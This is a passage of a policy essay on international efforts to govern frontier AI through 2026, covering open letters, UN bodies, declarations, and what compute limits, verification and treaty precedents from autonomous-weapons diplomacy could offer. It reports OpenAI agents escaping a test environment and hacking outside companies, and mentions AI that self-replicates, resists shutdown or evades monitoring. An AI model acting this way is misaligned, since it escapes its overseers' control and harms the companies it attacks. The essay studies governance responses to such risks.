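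China, France and India signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain did not (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). Their reasons were almost opposite, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not address national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Max Tegmark of FLI complained that the declaration ignored what governments had agreed at Bletchley (Knott, *Paris AI Summit summary*).

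### Red lines and superintelligence, autumn 2025

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. CeSIA is the French Center for AI Safety, and The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also included Russell and Tegmark, as well as Robert Trager, who had argued against a ban on autonomous weapons.

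The organisers drew a good deal on weapons diplomacy. Their examples of possible red lines include killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, alongside AI that copies itself without permission and AI that nobody can shut down. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty as evidence that middle-sized countries and civil society can write binding law without the largest military powers. Their deadline fell in the same year that Guterres and Spoljaric had set for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They also proposed similar routes, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states.

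The campaign left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats rather than endorsing any itself. This made the call easier to sign and postponed the arguments about definitions that had slowed the talks in Geneva. It also meant that no government had to accept or reject anything specific. In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty. By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. The campaign lists Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what he told the Paris summit or with his government's later conduct.

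A month after the red lines call, FLI published a shorter and more radical demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories by the day of publication, 22 October 2025. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported more than 50,000. Russell signed this one too, as Particle News' *700 leaders urge immediate halt to building superintelligent AI* reports.

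The signatories were more politically varied than those of the weapons letters. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Like the weapons campaigners, FLI used opinion research. Its press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced a poll showing that Americans did not want superintelligence. But the statement did not say which governments should impose the ban, in which forum or by when, whereas the weapons campaigners at least had the CCW to lobby.

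### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can adopt rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting for all member states. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, launched the dialogue that September with a speech on how fast AI was changing (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

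Their clearest achievement was wider participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). Small foreign ministries had also needed help to follow the autonomous weapons talks. The panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

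### The employees' letter of July 2026

The panel was reacting to events that had already changed the debate. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

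A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 within the week. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter's only request, as quoted by SmarterX, was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

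As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the employees wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need "at some point in the future". This modest request probably helps explain why chief executives could sign alongside their staff.

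Most signatories of the 2015 letter did not make weapons, whereas these people build the systems they are worried about. They could in principle refuse to build them, as some Google employees did over Project Maven, but their letter contained no such threat. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had been more confrontational, urging their companies to keep limits on military uses of AI after the Pentagon punished Anthropic (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

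Part of the industry was arguing for fewer restrictions. Shortly before the July letter, the signatories of another letter defended open models, which anyone can download and modify, and credited decades of innovation to the practice of building on existing technology (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign that letter. Amodei warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models.

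### September 2026 at the United Nations

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal with eighteen other countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, governments to share standards and reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The last phrase is the closest any large group of governments has come to the red lines campaign's idea.

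*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing at the call's launch. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. Of the seven states that had proposed a mandate in Geneva to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, only Ireland was among the first signatories. Turkey, which resists binding rules on those weapons, did sign, though exploring an institution commits a government to little.

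Two days later France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. Amodei told the council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly, and asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of losing control of the future. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to make controlling AI a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

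The objections came from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be free to choose their AI and warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides. He recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies favour. His warning about cliques resembles earlier complaints by Iran and Egypt about weapons conferences outside the UN.

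FLI held a forum on autonomous weapons in New York on the day the Security Council met. The next day, its president welcomed the leaders' speeches on frontier AI in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre 2026), but asked every country for four immediate measures: licences for AI systems, liability (including criminal liability for executives), a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a market ban on companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. In 2023 FLI had asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, but by 2026 it wanted national laws, which a government can pass without a treaty or a rival's consent.

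### The Paris Call

President Macron, who had hosted the 2025 summit that sidelined risk, held a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), in which governments and developers committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

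Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the Dutch list a day later, and Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government by 23 November. The United States took part in the discussion through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, co-organiser of the red lines campaign, said the text lacked teeth. It contains no shared limit on risk, which CeSIA had been asking governments for.

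| Text | States | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No |
| Norwegian–Finnish call, September 2026 | 20 at launch, 32 by 20 November | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 in the first count, 18 by 23 November | Not at launch | Not at launch | Yes |

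France's shift within 21 months is one of the larger changes in any government's statements about frontier AI. Campaigners made much the same arguments in February 2025 as in November 2026. The hacks by AI agents in between were new, and the Norwegian–Finnish call mentions AI systems that had evaded safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. This suggests that the incidents did more than the letters to cause the shift, although years of letters may have helped officials understand the incidents.

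### A framework within a year

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where he asked UN members to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework within a year, backed by credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The deadline he set in 2023 for autonomous weapons was about to pass unmet, and his successor will have to hold governments to the new deadline.

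His request was weaker than the one he had made on weapons. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for technology, described the framework as "not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) adds that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The figure measures attention and is little evidence of what any of the 135 would accept.

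The organisers kept military AI off the agenda, though Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that it was "absolutely unacceptable" for machines to choose whom to kill. The next day, in a single speech to the Security Council, he asked for common baselines and methods of verification for frontier AI, and for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

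Small states at Bridgetown wanted measures that the laboratories' proposals rarely include. Mottley said that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Macron similarly suggested by video that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before gaining access to markets.

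### The laboratory heads and Washington

In September Amodei also called publicly for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. On 29 September company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The July letter may have influenced the administration, but it did not produce the international effort the employees had requested.

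Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by demanding tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Burke, 2026) similarly suspected that the companies wanted public favour and control over their own safety rules, at a time when both had much to gain from stock-market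 listings and the midterm elections were close.

A company can sincerely fear its product and still profit from the rules it proposes, so its motives do not settle whether the rules are good. Regulatory capture explains some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Expensive assessments may well burden newcomers more than established companies, but a government that can block training could block Anthropic's too. The charge of capture does not fit the groups that wanted stricter rules because they distrusted the companies. In a September letter whose signatories included FLI and the CAIS Action Fund, ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, to require independent audits and to leave stronger state laws in force.

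On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different approach, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic also saw the need for a limit, but within days its Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He offered to collaborate.

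#### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. FLI had called for a similar ban eleven months earlier, but neither sponsor is known to have publicly credited its statement.

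Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Sanders's bill would cover AI systems people already use. Campaigners for a total ban on autonomous weapons had faced the same problem with weapons already in service. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

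#### Washington and Beijing

The American government rejected a global scheme but was willing to talk to China. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

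An incident channel is a modest commitment, but it is more practical than anything else the two governments have jointly accepted on frontier AI since Bletchley. It also covers the two countries missing from the launches of both the Norwegian–Finnish call and the Paris Call. The governments that signed those texts are not part of the dialogue.

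## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Campaigners on frontier AI have borrowed open letters, red lines and deadlines from the effort to limit autonomous weapons. Some see that effort as a rehearsal for governing more capable AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) similarly calls the effort a test of whether states can govern new military technology together. But a lesson from that effort carries over only if the circumstances that made it true also hold for frontier AI.

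### A function is harder to ban than an object

Autonomy is hard to ban because engineers can add it to almost any weapon and nobody can see it from outside. Frontier AI poses a similar problem, since a model's danger lies in what it can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* doubted that anyone could easily separate autonomous weapons from other weapons, and said a workable proposal should be written before a campaign starts. Horowitz and Macdonald noted that governments agreed to ban landmines before settling the definition, but thought autonomous weapons were too broad a category for that approach. A ban on "superintelligence" would face the same difficulty, since that category is at least as broad.

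The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best counterexample. It bans a purpose, since it forbids making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, whatever its formula. Its drafters also listed particular chemicals for inspectors to look for. AI regulators similarly need a quantity they can measure that roughly tracks the danger.

| Measure | What it tracks | When it is available | Main weakness |
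|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The size of a training run | Before training starts | Better methods achieve more with the same computation |
| Predictive score | How well a model has learned to predict text | During training | It misses later training, and companies can game it |
| Tested abilities | What the finished model can do | After training | Testers may miss an ability, and the model already exists |

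#### Computing power

A limit on computing power is the easiest of the three to enforce in advance. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty with such a cap but notes that it would not stop progress, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent models from becoming more capable.

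#### Predictive score

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure that would register such improvements. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of a text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback. The pretraining score, called loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

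Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), objects that loss leaves out the second stage of training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

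Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into pieces differently. A model that reads text in longer pieces makes fewer predictions, and each one is harder.

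#### Tested abilities

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closest to what governments fear. But no one can test a model until it exists, and by then someone could steal it. Tests also leave the most to argue about, because someone has to decide how hard to test and what counts as a pass. "Context-appropriate" control left similar room for argument in Geneva.

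The lesson about functions therefore holds for frontier AI, but less strictly. Nobody has proposed a number for how autonomous a missile is, while AI regulators have at least three imperfect numbers to combine. They could use computing power to decide which developers to inspect, and tests to decide what a developer may do next. The hardest objection to answer is that such a scheme governs only training. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware.

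### Labels that sound like the future

The term "killer robots" won attention but made existing technology sound like science fiction. Blinding lasers had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed them as one of several "future weapons". According to Rosert and Sauer, this made lasers seem less urgent than napalm. Diplomacy on lasers got further once Sweden and Switzerland raised them as a separate issue.

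"Superintelligence" probably had this effect until recently. At the Paris summit of February 2025, delegates heard that existential risk was science fiction. Since then, AI agents have broken into companies, and Washington has named its talks with Beijing a "super intelligence" dialogue. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's founders now discuss limits on superintelligence as a matter for current policy. A survey comparing the word with a plainer description would show how remote it still sounds.

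The word "superintelligence" also causes the same problem as "fully autonomous". A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away can support a ban without giving anything up, much as China supported a ban on weapons nobody was building. If lawmakers define the word broadly to prevent this, the ban covers systems already in use, which is *Reason*'s complaint about the Sanders bill. Describing a particular behaviour instead, such as AI that builds better AI, avoids some of these problems.

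A frightening label can still help. Rosert and Sauer mention that campaigners described nuclear weapons in terms of apocalyptic fear, but those weapons had already destroyed two cities, so people did not have to imagine the effects.

### Scientists and companies as messengers

Scientists won the campaign against autonomous weapons publicity and a hearing, but not a negotiating mandate, partly because most of them had nothing to withhold from a defence ministry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) nonetheless calls for researchers to negotiate alongside policy analysts and officials from different countries. Researchers have been on the record since 2015, and they could expect to join negotiations more easily than to change what governments accept.

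The people warning about frontier AI have more power than those who warned about autonomous weapons, because they run the companies that build the systems. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that their warnings call for urgent legal work between states. Companies can also act without waiting for a treaty. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Armed forces have released nothing comparable about how autonomous their weapons are.

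The same exchange shows why governments should not leave the rules to companies. Pachocki did not say where to set the first limit or when it should start. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over a measure that would bind them both, using internal data that outsiders cannot fully check. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it measured its models on only a small amount of text they had not trained on.

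The companies have more access than the scientists had, but it has not produced a mandate either. When Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council, the American representative still rejected new global governance. Rivalry also makes it hard for the companies to slow down together without a mandate. When Anthropic refused two military uses of its model, OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours.

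### A treaty without the great powers

If 120 states signed a strict treaty but the United States, China and Russia stayed out, the treaty's effect would depend on what it limited.

| | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members give up | Mines they own | Weapons that some of them build or buy | Models that few of them could build |
| Who is safer at once | People living near members' minefields | Civilians where members' armies fight | Hardly anyone, if American and Chinese companies carry on |
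| Pressure on states outside | Stigma, which the war in Ukraine weakened | Stigma, but breaches are hard to detect | Loss of sales and supplies, if members impose it |

When a member of the landmine treaty clears a minefield, the farmers who live there are safer whatever Russia does. But the danger from a frontier model is not confined to the country where it was trained, and very few companies can train the strongest ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much state funding. Five American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. If 120 other states promised not to build such systems, most would be giving up something they could not afford.

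*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reverses the approach Canada took with landmines. In its draft treaty, the United States and China lead, sit first on the governing council, and keep the number of other decision-makers small. This design includes the right states but assumes that both want a treaty, and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons neither the United States nor Russia wanted one.

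#### Markets and chips

The counter-argument is that states without leading AI companies still have customers and supplies that those companies need. Mia Mottley and Emmanuel Macron have both suggested making safety a condition of market access. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* develops this idea into an agreement whose members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

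The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan and Britain together would meet the economic condition but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. India was missing from the launch of the Norwegian–Finnish call, which was far less demanding.

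Advocates mention chips more than any other supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states controlling chip exports could withhold the best chips from any country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". That would work against a small country but would be much less useful against the United States, which leads the export controls.

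The best test so far concerns ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling some of ASML's older machines to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both countries about the talks.

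The Dutch had less leverage than it first seemed. They took months to impose controls, and ASML shipped many machines to China in the meantime, but the United States could have applied its own export rules to Dutch machines from the start. In October 2023 it did so for some of them. No former American official gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for Washington's patience, which came mainly from the Biden administration's commitment to its allies. A later administration might not share that commitment.

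Dylan concludes that a middle-sized country has leverage over a great power only if the great power cannot easily replace what the country supplies, would lose more than the country from a cut-off, and cannot force it to give in by retaliating elsewhere. ASML met the first condition, but it depends on American parts and licences, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for much else.

A coalition might do better. *The Future's Not Set* accepts the verdict on ASML but observes that middle powers have never pooled what they control. Germany and South Korea, for example, also purified about 69% of China's silicon, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge. If members acted together, they would also share the retaliation. But timing matters, according to the middle-power plan, because a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might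 accept even total isolation for a chance to win.

The landmine route could set conditions on what the leading companies sell abroad if enough large markets joined early, but it would not stop those companies.

### Thirteen years of talks

*Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) counts thirteen years of UN talks on autonomous weapons that produced no binding rules. For most of that time the delay seemed to do little harm, because few armies were using the weapons. By 2026 autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine, and the next report from Geneva is due in 2028.

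AI companies make much more progress in such a period. When the CCW's parties gave the expert group its last three-year task, in November 2023, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4. By the time the conference met to decide what to do with the result, it was GPT-6.2. OpenAI's scores suggest that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that most progress came from later training. The score then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model is further ahead. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern comes partly from how OpenAI measured the scores. The models' abilities are less open to dispute. Stanciuc describes models progressing from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open mathematical problems.

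The lesson about pace applies more strongly to frontier AI than to weapons, and any fixed number in a treaty would soon be out of date. Finke also proposes letting states leave on four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to respond if an outsider caught up. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice.

Diplomacy can be fast. Governments finished the landmine treaty fourteen months after Canada's invitation. In Geneva, states that did not want a treaty on autonomous weapons caused the delay, and faster meetings would not have changed their minds. A serious incident might change a government's mind, as the hacks of July 2026 apparently helped to change France's.

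### Verification

Sauer objected to counting autonomous weapons because a software update could change them overnight. Training a frontier model takes large data centres with visible power supplies, so inspectors have something to find. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement in which the United States and China would declare to each other in advance any training run above a certain size, but would accept no cap. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with inventories of chips and ask for access if they did not match.

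Even this modest agreement faces the old problem that inspections provide reassurance but also opportunities to spy. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The two governments settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which they could not check without inspections. An AI agreement might likewise cover huge training runs and leave out research on algorithms, which is harder to detect.

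Daley's main argument is that in AI, solving one part of the problem can make another worse. More detailed records would reassure a rival but might reveal how a company trains its models. Hiding the details would protect secrets but leave doubts, which opponents at home could use to demand more inspections. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating but also infer secrets from the same records.

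One country might also face most of the verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, so China monitors American development and faces little monitoring itself. The Senate seems unlikely to accept that. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technologically capable middle powers could gain influence by running audits and certification schemes that neither great power trusts the other to run.

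Frontier AI is therefore easier to verify than autonomous weapons, at least while training needs so many chips. Daley adds the condition that both governments must prefer mutual warning to surprise. Inspectors cannot create that preference, and a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have no reason to give warning.

### Deadlines

António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The Review Conference made that impossible, and no government faced any consequences for it. The Future of Life Institute responded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that the issue must go elsewhere. The red lines campaign also chose the end of 2026 as its deadline, and Guterres has now asked for a framework on AI within a year.

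Canada's deadline for the landmine treaty worked because Canada was hosting the signing and would go ahead with whoever came. In Geneva, the main deadline was the expiry of the expert group's mandate, and it hurt supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty, who gave way at the end in both 2021 and 2026.

The frontier AI deadlines so far resemble the one Guterres set for weapons. Some proposals avoid the problem by changing what happens if nobody agrees. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would stay below a limit until they understood their models well enough, so a missed milestone would leave the limit in place. Finke considers a treaty that expires after a fixed period unless members renew it, and warns that developers who expected it to lapse would spend the time preparing larger training runs. A company can also withdraw a voluntary limit, as Google did with its promise on weapons.

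### Which precedent fits

Some scholars think weapons campaigns are the wrong model for frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys writers who draw on nuclear arms control and lists other proposed models, including the chemical and biological weapons treaties, civil aviation, the physics laboratory CERN and the UN's climate science panel.

Like nuclear arms control, controlling frontier AI requires a few powerful states to agree and to be able to check on each other. Finke thinks governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and sees a similar belief among the AI leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the analogy is weak on states' motives for agreeing. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has worked only between equals and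 that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. Finke uses an estimate that puts the lead at about seven months. Daley recommends borrowing the methods of nuclear verification without assuming the same strategic bargain, which rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other.

Mahmood's claim is too strong as a general rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes both nuclear-armed states and many states without nuclear weapons. The states without them accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and a similar exchange might appeal to countries that want AI but cannot build it.

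The chemical weapons treaty is a better model for technology that is mostly civilian. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories, and its members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, a precedent cited in the middle-power plan. The United States and Russia joined and destroyed the stocks they declared. However, many armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by then, and few people expect companies or governments to lose interest in AI. The biological weapons treaty is a warning, since it has no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining.

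The aviation approach requires the least of governments. They only had to agree that planes crossing their borders should meet common standards, not that aircraft were a menace. The International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt standards by a two-thirds vote of its council, and a country can turn away aircraft that fall short. Companies accept this because they want to land their planes. The approach resembles what Mottley asked for in Bridgetown, and it would suit independent testing and incident reports well. It would protect much less against an AI model doing harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test.

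Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recommends several linked agreements on emerging technology instead of a single treaty. For frontier AI, that could mean aviation-style rules for products on the market and a warning agreement between Washington and Beijing for the largest training runs. Either could go ahead if the other were vetoed.
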